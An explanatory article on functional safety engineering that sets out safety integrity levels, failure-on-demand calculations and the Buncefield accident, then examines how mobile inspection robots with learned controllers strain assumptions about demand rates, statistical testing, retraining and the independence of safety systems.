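# Functional safety for autonomous robots that make their own decisions

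## What is a safety function, and why is it kept apart from ordinary control?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with functions that make a machine or plant safe when its ordinary control fails. Examples are a pressure switch that shuts off a boiler's fuel and a gate switch that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its cell. Engineers design these functions separately from the equipment that runs the machine day to day, set a limit on how often each function may fail, and must show that it stays within that limit.

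The practice was developed for fixed equipment such as refineries, furnaces and robot arms bolted to a factory floor. Designers could list the hazards of such equipment in advance and estimate from records how often its parts failed. Both are harder for a mobile robot whose controller (the software that chooses and carries out its ordinary behaviour) was partly trained on data. Nuclear operators want these robots for inspections, often in places where nobody can go to rescue a failed robot, and they must justify the safety system to a regulator. How much of the older practice will transfer to these robots depends on what it consists of, and the example of a storage tank can introduce most of it.

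### A tank, a controller and a switch

A pump fills a tank with petrol. A level controller reads a gauge and stops the flow when the tank reaches its working level. A separate switch sits higher up the wall. If liquid reaches it, a relay closes a shut-off valve in the inlet pipe, whatever the controller is doing.

The terms for this arrangement come from IEC 61511-1, the process industries' standard. *IS/IEC 61511-1:2003* (2009), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reproduces its first edition unchanged. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the petrol. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Safety is "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe tank could still overflow. The safe state is a condition of the plant and its surroundings in which the risk from the hazard is acceptable. For the tank, this means the inlet is shut and the level is steady below the brim.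 Some safe states last only as long as something actively maintains them, which matters a good deal for robots but hardly at all for a tank.

A safety function is a defined action that brings the plant to its safe state, or keeps it there, when a stated dangerous condition arises. It must be specific enough to test, such as "close the inlet when the level reaches the switch" rather than "keep the tank safe". A safety function that instruments carry out with a stated grade of dependability is a safety instrumented function, or SIF. A SIF has a sensor (the switch), a decision element (the relay) and a final element (the valve). The low wall around the tank, called a bund, also reduces the risk, but it is not a SIF because it contains no instruments.

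A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act. The switch and the valve do nothing between demands, so a fault can stay hidden until the next demand or test, according to teaching notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Engineers call the periodic check for such faults a proof test.

Before building anything, the designers write down the safe state, the demand rate they expect, the level at which the switch trips and the time the valve has to close. These depend on each other. If petrol enters at 10,000 litres a minute and the valve needs two minutes to close, up to 20,000 litres more will enter after the switch trips, so the switch has to sit low enough to leave room for it. Once closed, the valve normally stays closed until someone deliberately resets it.

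### How dependable the switch has to be

Suppose the level controller fails, in a way that would overfill the tank, 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. Suppose too that the company and its regulator will tolerate one overflow per 1,000 years. An overflow needs a controller failure and then a failure of the switch to respond, so

overflows per year = demands per year × probability that the function fails on demand.

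The probability may therefore be at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, or 5 failures in 1,000 demands. Put the other way round, the function has to cut the frequency of overflows by a factor of 200. (The tolerable figure is a ceiling. In many countries, Britain among them, the company must go on reducing the risk below it until the cost is out of proportion to the gain.)

Whether a particular switch is good enough depends on its hidden faults. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, those that disable the function without giving any sign, and let T be the time between proof tests. Just after a test the function works. At a time t later, the probability that it has died is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. This probability climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, then drops back to zero at the next test, so its average is

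PFDavg ≈ λT / 2,

where PFDavg stands for the average probability of failure on demand. A single channel, meaning one switch, one relay and one valve with no duplicates, might have λ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a test every year (8,760 hours) the average is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 2.2 × 10⁻³. That is under half of what the tank allows, and it implies one overflow in roughly 2,300 years.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, describe the same quantity as the fraction of time the function is dead. For this switch, that is about 19 hours in an average year. They also show that when the sensor, decision element and final element are independent and individually reliable, the total is close to the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so an excellent relay cannot make up for a poor valve. A single event that would disable the whole function, such as loss of its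 power supply, adds another term to the sum.

The short formula assumes that every test finds every dangerous fault and that repairs take almost no time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the fuller version, which adds repair time and the failures that the equipment's own diagnostics detect. The λT/2 term dominates in most simple cases because an undetected failure leaves the tank unprotected for half the test interval on average, while a detected one does so only until it is repaired.

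Standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, using two scales. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before.

| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
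| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's switch, at 2.2 × 10⁻³, falls in SIL 2, but the band is wide enough that a function can be inside it and still miss its target. If the company stretched the test interval to three years, the average would rise to 6.6 × 10⁻³, which is still SIL 2 by the table but not good enough for this tank. The longest interval that works is 20,000 hours, a little over two years.

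The per-demand scale suits functions that act rarely, up to about once a year. The hourly scale applies to functions that act more often or that prevent the danger continuously, such as a speed limit on a moving machine. When demands are frequent, multiplying them by the failure probability overestimates the accident rate. With 50 demands a year and the same switch, this gives one accident every nine years. But the switch fails only about once in 230 years, and each failure can cause only one accident before somebody notices, so the accident rate cannot exceed the failure rate. Yearly testing also helps very little here, because the next demand will nearly always reveal the fault before the test does. A mobile robot that stops for obstacles several times a shift belongs on the hourly scale.

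SIL 4 is close to theoretical in process plants. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, by changing the process or adding another layer of protection, because this level of performance is so hard to reach and maintain over a plant's life.

### Random and systematic failure

The formula covers only random hardware failures, which are one of the two ways a safety function fails. These failures come from wear, corrosion and other physical decay. Nobody can say when a particular relay will stick, but a large population of relays sticks at a steady rate, λ. The other kind, systematic failures, come from mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or upkeep, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. Replacing the part with an identical one leaves the mistake in place, so engineers have to change the design or the procedure to remove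 it.

Software has only systematic failures. A program does not wear out, and it does the same thing whenever it has the same inputs and internal state. (If a memory chip decays and corrupts the program, that is a hardware failure.) A fault in a program is there from the first day, though the program may look erratic because the inputs that trigger the fault turn up at irregular times. Every copy has the same fault, so running two copies gives no protection against it. For learned software, the possible mistakes also include the choice of training data.

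Under IEC 61511's definitions, engineers can predict the rate of random failures but cannot statistically quantify systematic ones, because they cannot easily foresee the events that lead to them. A SIL therefore has two parts. The hardware has to meet the number in the table, and the standards prescribe ways of working to guard against systematic failure, such as reviews, tests, controlled changes and the use of competent staff. These requirements grow stricter as the level rises, but nobody derives a failure rate from them.

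An accident in England shows how little the number can be worth on its own. On the night of 10 December 2005, a petrol delivery was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environment regulators, describes a tank equipped much like the one above, with a gauge for the control room and an independent high-level switch to shut off the flow. The gauge stuck at 03:05 the next morning, and none of the three alarms sounded because they all depended on its reading. The independent switch also failed to shut off the flow. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped. HSE's *Buncefield response* records over 40 people injured, no deaths, and convictions of five companies, with almost £10 million in fines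 and costs.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position after each test, but the manufacturer had not made this clear. The installers seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after each periodic test the lever either stayed in the disabled position or was free to drop into it. Nothing in the switch had worn out, and no value of λ describes this kind of failure. According to the λT/2 formula, more frequent tests would have made the switch more reliable, but every test was another chance to leave it disabled.

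### Why protection stands apart from control

Standards separate protection from ordinary control, even when the level controller already has a gauge and can stop the flow. One reason is that multiplying 0.2 by 0.005 in the tank calculation is valid only if a controller failure doesn't affect whether the switch works. If both relied on one gauge, the fault that overfilled the tank would also disable the protection against overfilling, which is an example of common-cause failure. Separation also limits how much equipment anyone has to justify. A controller is large, does many jobs, and engineers alter it often, while a switch, a relay and a valve are few enough to analyse completely. Under the rules in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, any hardware or software that could impair a SIF counts as part of the safety system and must meet the highest SIL in it. Combining protection with control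 would bring the whole controller, and every later change to it, under that rule, whereas a separate controller can remain an ordinary industrial product.

The drawback is that designers can give an ordinary controller very little credit for safety. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, however good its record. Nor may they claim that it reduces a risk by a factor of 10 or more unless they build it to the safety standard. The figure of 0.2 failures a year for the tank meets the first limit.

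The controller and the safety system may still exchange information, and they may even share a device if an analysis shows that the overall risk remains acceptable. The standard also calls for a manual shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the decision element.

Robot designers have begun to copy this arrangement. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a nuclear storage pond. When whiskers around its hull touch something, they press switches that open relays and cut power to the propellers. The device is crude, since a cleverer robot could have steered round the obstacle, but its simplicity allows a strong claim about how it will behave and how rarely it will fail. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, give a wheeled inspection robot a separate program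 whose only job is to stop it when an obstacle comes within five centimetres. In both designs, the safety claim does not depend on the navigation software.

### The standards and how they relate

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the parent standard for functional safety and covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The first edition appeared in 1998, and the second, which IEC (2010) describes as a thorough revision, appeared in 2010. The standard is meant to give committees in each industry a base for writing their own standards, and to be used directly where no such standard exists.

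A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. According to IEC (2026), voting on the final text of Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the text was still listed as in development in the middle of that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, so the 2010 edition stands for now. The new scope names artificial intelligence as a class of software technology, but Part 1 contains few rules on learned controllers. Its requirements on artificial intelligence, human factors and security apply only to the hazard and risk analysis, and refer to guidance elsewhere. The summary of changes points to specific clauses for human factors and security, but not for artificial intelligence.

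IEC 61511, first published in 2003, is the version for process plant. The current text is the 2016 edition with an amendment that IEC (2017) incorporated. The contents list from IEC (2026) shows that the set sold as "IEC 61511:2026" has the same main text. Manufacturers of new safety devices follow IEC 61508, while the people who design and run a plant's safety systems mostly follow IEC 61511. Both the 2003 and the current texts put inherently safe design ahead of any added protection. For example, a tank too large for the delivery to fill needs no switch. IEC 61511 excludes nuclear power generation, which has its own standard for instrumentation and control, IEC 61513, now in a third edition from IEC (2026).

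Machinery standards developed differently. ISO 13849 descends from a 1990s European standard that graded control circuits by their structure, for instance by whether a single fault could disable them. It now combines structure with failure rates, the share of faults that diagnostics catch, and resistance to common-cause failure to give a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 62061 has a similar scope but uses SILs. Its 2021 edition extends it to non-electrical equipment and aligns its definitions with IEC 61508. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, recommends these two standards to machine users and integrators on its page *EN 61508*, describing them as much less complex than IEC 61508.

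ISO 10218 is specific to industrial robots, and ISO revised both its parts in 2025. Broadly, it sets out which protective functions a robot and its installation need, while ISO 13849 or IEC 62061 gives the method for grading them. ISO 10218 also covers robots that share space with people and protect them by, for example, slowing down as someone approaches or limiting the force of a contact.

### The fenced robot cell

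The classic robot installation applies all this with very little equipment. An arm is bolted to the floor inside a fence it cannot reach across. The only way in is a gate with an interlock, a switch that detects whether the gate is closed. When someone opens the gate, the interlock breaks two separate circuits, and a safety relay or safety-rated computer then releases two contactors. These are heavy-duty switches wired in series with the motors' power supply, so either one can cut the power alone. Springs then clamp brakes onto the joints, because the brakes need power to stay open. The arm stays without power until everyone has left, the gate is shut and somebody outside presses a reset button.

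In the terms used for the tank, the hazard is the moving arm and the demand is the opening of the gate while it moves. The SIF consists of the interlock, the relay and the contactors, and the safe state is an arm at rest with its power off. A machine that becomes safe when its power is removed is fail-passive. It tolerates many faults without special provision, since a cut cable or a dead power supply also stops the robot. Some standards require this approach. The furnace standard ISO 13577, in the text on nlfnorm.cz, permits a safe state only through de-energised circuits. A walking robot would fall over if its power were cut, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses that exception to show how far the existing machinery standards depend on removing power to make a machine safe.

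Figures in the same paper show how easily a conventional safety function can meet its failure limit. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, the button and its input account for about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour and the safety computer for 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together they account for about 6 per cent of the 10⁻⁷ that SIL 3 permits, which leaves ample room for the two contactors.

Where parts have to pass in and out, a light curtain often replaces the gate. It is a row of light beams, and the arm stops when a person's body interrupts them. The curtain has to be far enough from the arm for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to stop, that distance is at least 0.8 metres, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand.

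None of these calculations involves the program that moves the arm. The fence confines the hazard to a known space, and the power cut stops any motion the program could have commanded. The owner could replace the program with a learned controller and leave the gate, the relay and the contactors as they are, as long as the arm moves no faster than before and cannot reach over the fence or throw what it is holding.

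## Which assumptions fail when learned software chooses what the robot does?

A mobile robot with a learned controller has no fence around it, and it challenges five assumptions that engineers made for the tank and the cell: that they could list the hazards in advance, that demands were rare and came at a known rate, that they could analyse the controller's faults, that the surroundings were fixed, and that the system would stay as it was when they assessed it. These assumptions fail to very different degrees. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic machines in controlled places, not machines that make their own decisions. Anderson and Dennis take nearly the opposite view, at least for nuclear sites.

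### What learned controllers do in robots

A programmed arm replays positions that an engineer taught it, perhaps with a few branches for a missing part or a full tray. Anyone who reads the program can list every motion it can command.

Learned software can replace a small or a large part of such a program. In Anderson and Dennis's hypothetical pond boat, a trained image classifier helps with navigation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables and uses neural networks to interpret its sonar images. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, traces how language models then took over more of the work. In SayCan, the model plans the task at a high level and the robot executes the plan. In Code as Policies, the model writes the robot's program. In RT-2, the model is trained jointly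 on web data and robot demonstrations, and it produces the robot's actions as if they were words.

Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 use a single neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. *What Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Means for the Future of Autonomous Machines* (Singh, 2026) describes a current example, Gemini Robotics, as combining reasoning with motor control so that robots can adapt to new challenges. No engineer wrote these robots' motions, and a change in the lighting or the wording of the instruction can alter them. A chatbot's operator can filter a bad answer before anyone reads it, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that no filter can correct a robot's action once it has happened.

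### Listing the hazards

Most of a robot's hazards are physical. Its mass and top speed limit how hard it can hit something, and its battery can catch fire whatever software it runs. For the pond boat, Anderson and Dennis consider splashing from the propellers, a disabled robot that nobody can retrieve, a hydrogen explosion at the surface, and a collision with the pond's walls or contents. A boat steered by a person on the bank would have the same hazards. Farrell and colleagues list similar hazards for a drone that inspects underground mines, such as collisions with the mine's equipment and, at worst, a fire or explosion.

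A learned controller adds new ways of reaching these hazards. An engineer can list most of the ways a tank can overflow, such as a stuck gauge or a jammed valve, but nobody can list every image that might lead a neural network to drive into a wall. This matters less if the safety function responds to the hazard rather than its cause. The boat's whisker switches operate on contact, whether the controller misread a reflection or a current pushed the boat sideways. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) likewise argues that a robot may need vision and language to work out which object to approach, but that range or position measurements are enough to determine whether moving forward would break a collision limit.

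Other hazards depend on what objects are and what they are for. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, a robot can violate the requirements of its task even when it executes every motion correctly. For example, it might gently set a container on the wrong shelf, next to something that should never be near it, and no range sensor would detect the mistake. A robot with a gripper has many more hazards of this kind than one that only drives around and takes pictures.

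The list also depends on the task. Anderson and Dennis hold that an analysis of a robot's behaviour can support a safety case by itself only if it covers the specific task and place. A programmed robot keeps its task until an engineer changes the program, but a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model can be given a new task in one typed sentence, so it may be doing something that nobody analysed. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where one of the difficulties raised was the use of robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. The operator can make the assumption hold again by accepting only instructions that the hazard analysis covers, but then loses much of the flexibility that made the model attractive.

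### Five stops an hour

The tank's demand rate was 0.2 a year, and the company could estimate it from records of similar level controllers. A robot's demand rate depends on how well its controller avoids obstacles in a particular building, so nobody knows it until the robot has worked there. The frequent stops in the Safe-ROS trials suggest that the rate can also be high.

Suppose a robot carries a safety channel exactly as reliable as the tank's, with 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour and a proof test every year. The robot triggers it 5 times an hour, day and night, which comes to 43,800 demands a year. Multiplying demands by failure probability, as for the tank, gives

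43,800 × 2.19 × 10⁻³ ≈ 96 accidents per year.

This is absurd, because the channel fails only 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³ times a year, or about once in 228 years. The multiplication assumes that a failed channel stays failed until the next annual test, on average half a year and 21,900 demands later, and counts each of those demands as an accident.

Analog Devices, in *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, gives an equation from an IEC technical report that covers both cases:

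accidents per year = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2)).

λ is the number of dangerous failures per year, D is the number of demands per year and T is the time between tests in years. Faults arise at random moments, on average T/2 before the next test, and the bracketed term is the probability of at least one demand in that time. For the tank, DT/2 is 0.1 and the bracketed term is 0.095, which gives 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ overflows a year, close to the 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ from simple multiplication. For the robot, the bracketed term is effectively 1, so the accident rate equals the failure rate of 4.4 × 10⁻³ a year. This is about ten times the tank's rate, although the robot makes 219,000 times as many demands.

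The robot's figure is based on two assumptions. The first, that every failed demand does harm, is pessimistic because many missed stops would end in a harmless bump. The second, that somebody finds and repairs the failed channel at the next demand, is optimistic for a robot alone in a sealed room. If nobody noticed the failure for a day, the robot would make 120 demands without protection, and the expected number of accidents would rise to about 0.5 a year.

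A sensor that overlooks obstacles does not follow this equation. Suppose a laser scanner in perfect working order misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 because the obstacle is black, transparent or thinner than the gap between two beams. Nothing has broken, so the accident does not lead to a repair, and every later demand carries the same risk. The accident rate is therefore the number of demands times the miss rate. With 43,800 demands a year, that gives 43,800 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 4.4 accidents a year, or about one every twelve weeks.

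| | Tank | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.2 | 43,800 |
| Demands × average failure probability | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 96 (absurd) |
| Accidents per year from hardware failure | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Accidents per year if the sensor misses 1 demand in 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 |

On the hourly scale, the claim about hardware therefore doesn't depend on the demand rate, but the claim about detection still does. For misses to cause no more accidents than hardware failures do, the scanner could miss only 1 obstacle in 10 million. The designers could instead improve the controller so that it triggers the safety function less often. If it did so once a day, the same scanner would allow about 0.04 accidents a year. But the safety claim would then depend on how the learned controller behaves, which separating control from protection was meant to avoid.

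Process engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the example of a gas flare system. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the permitted failure probability falls from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the proof tests needed to achieve it rise from about 4 to 36 a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment, and propose counting successful responses to demands as tests. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, had already derived an approximation for the average failure probability on that basis. The whitepaper also notes that IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to tolerate one hardware fault when demands are frequent, but not when they are rare. Under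 that rule, the tank's single channel would be unacceptable on the robot, whatever its calculated failure rate.

Frequent demands may also change the failure rate, λ. A contactor that opens 43,800 times a year wears in a way that a tank valve does not, so a λ taken from equipment that seldom moves no longer applies. Anderson and Dennis want some assurance that the boat's whiskers will not operate too often, because the parts would deteriorate and because an operator tired of constant stops may ignore or disable the whiskers.

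### Counting failures when nobody can analyse the faults

Engineers can usually trace a fault in an ordinary program to particular lines and correct them, but a neural network has no line that corresponds to a decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* concludes that current tools cannot verify controllers built around a large pretrained model, where one network handles perception, language and the choice of action. Farrell and colleagues write that rule-based software is easier to inspect and verify, while learned software usually copes better with large and varied problems. Anderson and Dennis judged that nobody could yet base a safety claim on the learned parts of the boat's navigation.

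Letting learned software choose the robot's actions weakens the safety argument less than it seems to, because classical functional safety relies very little on even a well-understood controller. Designers can assume that the controller may command any motion at any time, and check whether the safety system could handle it.

Engineers can still count failures where analysis is impossible. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that systematic failures can be quantified, although IEC 61511 treats them as impossible to quantify. Nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make a faulty program fail or when they will arise, and a probability can express that uncertainty.

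If a function fails with probability p on each demand, the chance that it survives n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this falls to 1 per cent when n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999), or about 4,600. About 4,600 demands without a failure therefore support the claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that p is at most 0.001. The number of failure-free demands needed is about 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence and 3/p for 95 per cent.

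Frequent demands make testing faster. A robot that makes 5 demands an hour on its scanner completes 4,600 in 38 days, which is enough to show that the scanner misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 if there are no failures. But at 5 demands an hour, 1 failure in 1,000 would allow 44 accidents a year. Showing that the scanner misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000 takes just over a year of failure-free running, and showing 1 in 10 million takes about 1,050 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

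Nuclear engineers have used this method. The Sizewell B reactor in England has a software-based primary protection system that shuts the reactor down. The system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators accepted 1 failure in 1,000 instead, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be made. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that 5,000 simulated demands supported the revised figure.

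Reactor protection suits such tests unusually well. The software normally returns to the same initial state after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next, and the right response to every simulated incident is to shut the reactor down. A robot continues from where it stopped, and if its scanner missed the cable once, the cable may still be there to be missed on the next pass. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to expect such clusters of failures, for instance when conditions enter a range that the software handles badly and stay there. A long run without failures is then ambiguous, because an unreliable system could also run for long periods between clusters without failing. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can eventually become less confident as successful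 tests accumulate.

### Surroundings that the robot chooses

The fence around a robot cell keeps the arm's surroundings fixed. A mobile robot's controller picks the route, which determines the obstacles, floors and lighting that the safety function has to deal with. The robot can also change its surroundings, for example by knocking over a stand in the aisle.

On public roads the assumption fails even if the vehicle and the road network stay the same. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), adverse conditions make up 14 per cent of the situations a car meets in winter and 9 per cent in summer, so a failure record from one season does not transfer directly to the other.

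This assumption is easier to meet in nuclear buildings. Anderson and Dennis point out that a nuclear accident may be worse than a road accident but that the environment is generally well constrained. The nuclear example in Abeywickrama and colleagues' report assumes that the robot has a detailed map of its inspection points, that its charger is outside the room, and that radiation levels stay stable once it starts work. Site staff can enforce or check each of these conditions. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) expect vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, to be easier to assess than ordinary autonomous cars, partly because they face less pressure to change quickly. Of the five assumptions, a site operator can come closest to restoring this one, by locking the room and surveying it before each mission.

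### What retraining does to the evidence

Once frozen, a learned controller is as fixed as any other program. But manufacturers have good reasons to retrain it, since training on more data may help it avoid more obstacles. *Physical AI* lists changes caused by learning among the sources of risk, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include retraining among the changes that cast doubt on earlier evidence.

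The amount of doubt depends on what the 4,600 demands tested. If they tested the controller, retraining has since changed it, and the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. If they tested a separate safety function, that function is unchanged, but the retrained controller may place a different mix of demands on it. For example, the old controller may have kept the robot in the middle of the corridor, while the new one may save time by steering it close to the pipes. The failure probability measured earlier was an average over the old mix of demands and may not apply to the new one.

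Bishop and Povyakalo calculated how far such a shift can weaken a claim. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, which supports a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence. Only 6 of the tests (0.2 per cent) belong to the rarest class. If that class grows to 10.2 per cent of real demands, the bound rises fortyfold to 4 × 10⁻², even though the system has not changed. Six successes limit the failure probability for the rare class only to 0.39 or less, with the same confidence, and 0.102 × 0.39 is about 0.04.

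Another 300 tests of the rare class, only a tenth of the original total, would lower the bound to 2.2 × 10⁻³, and 300 more for every class would restore the original 10⁻³ for any shift of that size. A robot's owner could therefore prepare for retraining by testing the scanner heavily on obstacles the present controller seldom approaches. But the method needs a list of classes and assumes that the function's reliability within each class stays the same. A new controller that approaches the same pipe faster, or from a different angle, would break that assumption.

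The other approach in the literature is conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution describing what an assessor believes before the test, and update it with the results. Because few assessors can justify a complete distribution, the conservative version requires only one or two statements that they can defend. It then takes the least favourable result among all priors consistent with those statements.

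Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure, from the way engineers built a function, that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and needs to show that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20 per cent just above 1 in 1,000. After n demands without failure, the assessor's confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ),

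which reaches 99 per cent after about 3,600 demands. An assessor who started only 50 per cent sure would need about 5,100.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots with no catastrophic failures on record. AI systems do fail in operation, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends it to records with some failures.

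*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) analyses the case closest to retraining. Suppose the old software fails with a known probability p, and the assessor has confidence c that the new software is no worse. Before any tests of the new version, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − (1 − p)c. With p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, this is about 0.011, eleven times the old figure, because the remaining 1 per cent of doubt allows for a version that always fails. Even if the assessor were certain that the new version is no worse, this upper limit would fall only to p.

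They also warn against using everything known about the old software as the prior for the new software, even when the new software is certainly better. An improvement may turn a very bad program, which tests would soon expose, into a moderately bad one that can pass a large number of tests.

Old evidence still has some value. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example, if the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter situations can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as the old record grows. Their calculation assumes the car's software stays the same and leaves updates to future work, so it is still unknown how much old evidence would count towards a retrained controller.

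Manufacturers often retrain software because something went wrong. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume the correction made no difference, than to discard the old record and start again.

All of these methods need good logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records that do not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the braking was necessary. If four of the robot's five hourly stops are for obstacles that do not exist,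 only one is a real demand, and collecting the 4,600 demands takes more than six months instead of 38 days.

### Does autonomy by itself call for new safeguards?

Anderson and Dennis assert that autonomy alone does not always require new safeguards. They would start with the hazards of the task and add protection only where analysis shows it is needed, to avoid unnecessary or over-engineered safety systems. Participants in the workshop behind Farrell and colleagues' report took a partly similar view. They accepted that many of the problems they discussed also affect conventional systems, but thought these problems were more pressing when a machine makes decisions with little or no human oversight.

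The pond boat is a favourable case for this argument. Anderson and Dennis put the radiation dose from a collision at below 2 millisieverts, which depends on the pond and its contents, not on whether a person or software is steering. The whiskers cut the power on contact in either case, so the hazard, its severity and the way to stop it are the same for an autonomous boat as for a remotely driven one.

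The demand rate, which is how often the safety function has to act, may change when learned software replaces a human driver. If a robot's safety function misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, a careful human driver who triggers it once a week can expect an accident about every 190 years. A learned controller that triggers the same function 5 times an hour in the same room would have about 4.4 accidents a year. Here autonomy has added no new hazard and may need no new kind of safeguard, but the existing one has become far too weak. In other cases, a person driving over a poor video link may hit more things than the software would. Somebody has to measure both rates before deciding that the old safeguard is enough.

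A human driver may also have protected the plant in ways that nobody wrote down, such as noticing a leak or stopping for a colleague who had walked into the wrong area. Abeywickrama and colleagues report a similar point from the workshop's discussion of railway inspection, that human-operated systems can often deal better with trespassers and other uncontrolled events. If the earlier operation relied on the driver for safety in this way, the autonomous robot does need a new safeguard, even though none of the listed hazards is new.

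## How independent can a safety system be when it rides on the same robot?

The tank's high-level switch had its own sensor, wiring and valve, none of which depended on the gauge. A small inspection robot has to carry its controller and safety system on one chassis, and it usually runs both from one battery. Independence means that no single fault or event can disable both, and hardly any robot fully meets that definition. Anderson and Dennis want a guard to be "diverse, independent and segregated" from the robot's control system, sensors and actuators. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) has a more practical test, which treats independence as adequate if neither a failure of the non-safety functions nor access to their programming can cause a dangerous failure of the safety instrumented function (SIF).

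### What a small robot can separate

Designers can check independence one item at a time. The table does this for a wheeled robot of about 20 kg that can carry a few kilograms of extra equipment. The weights and power figures are rough estimates for off-the-shelf parts.

| Item | Feasible on a small robot? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Yes | Contact switches: under 0.2 kg, almost no power. Second laser scanner: about 1 kg, 5 to 10 W and a clear view |
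| Processor | Yes | Under 0.1 kg, about 1 W, a board the size of a playing card |
| Software | Yes | No weight, but months of work |
| Power | For the electronics, yes; for the motors, rarely | 0.2 to 0.5 kg for a small battery |
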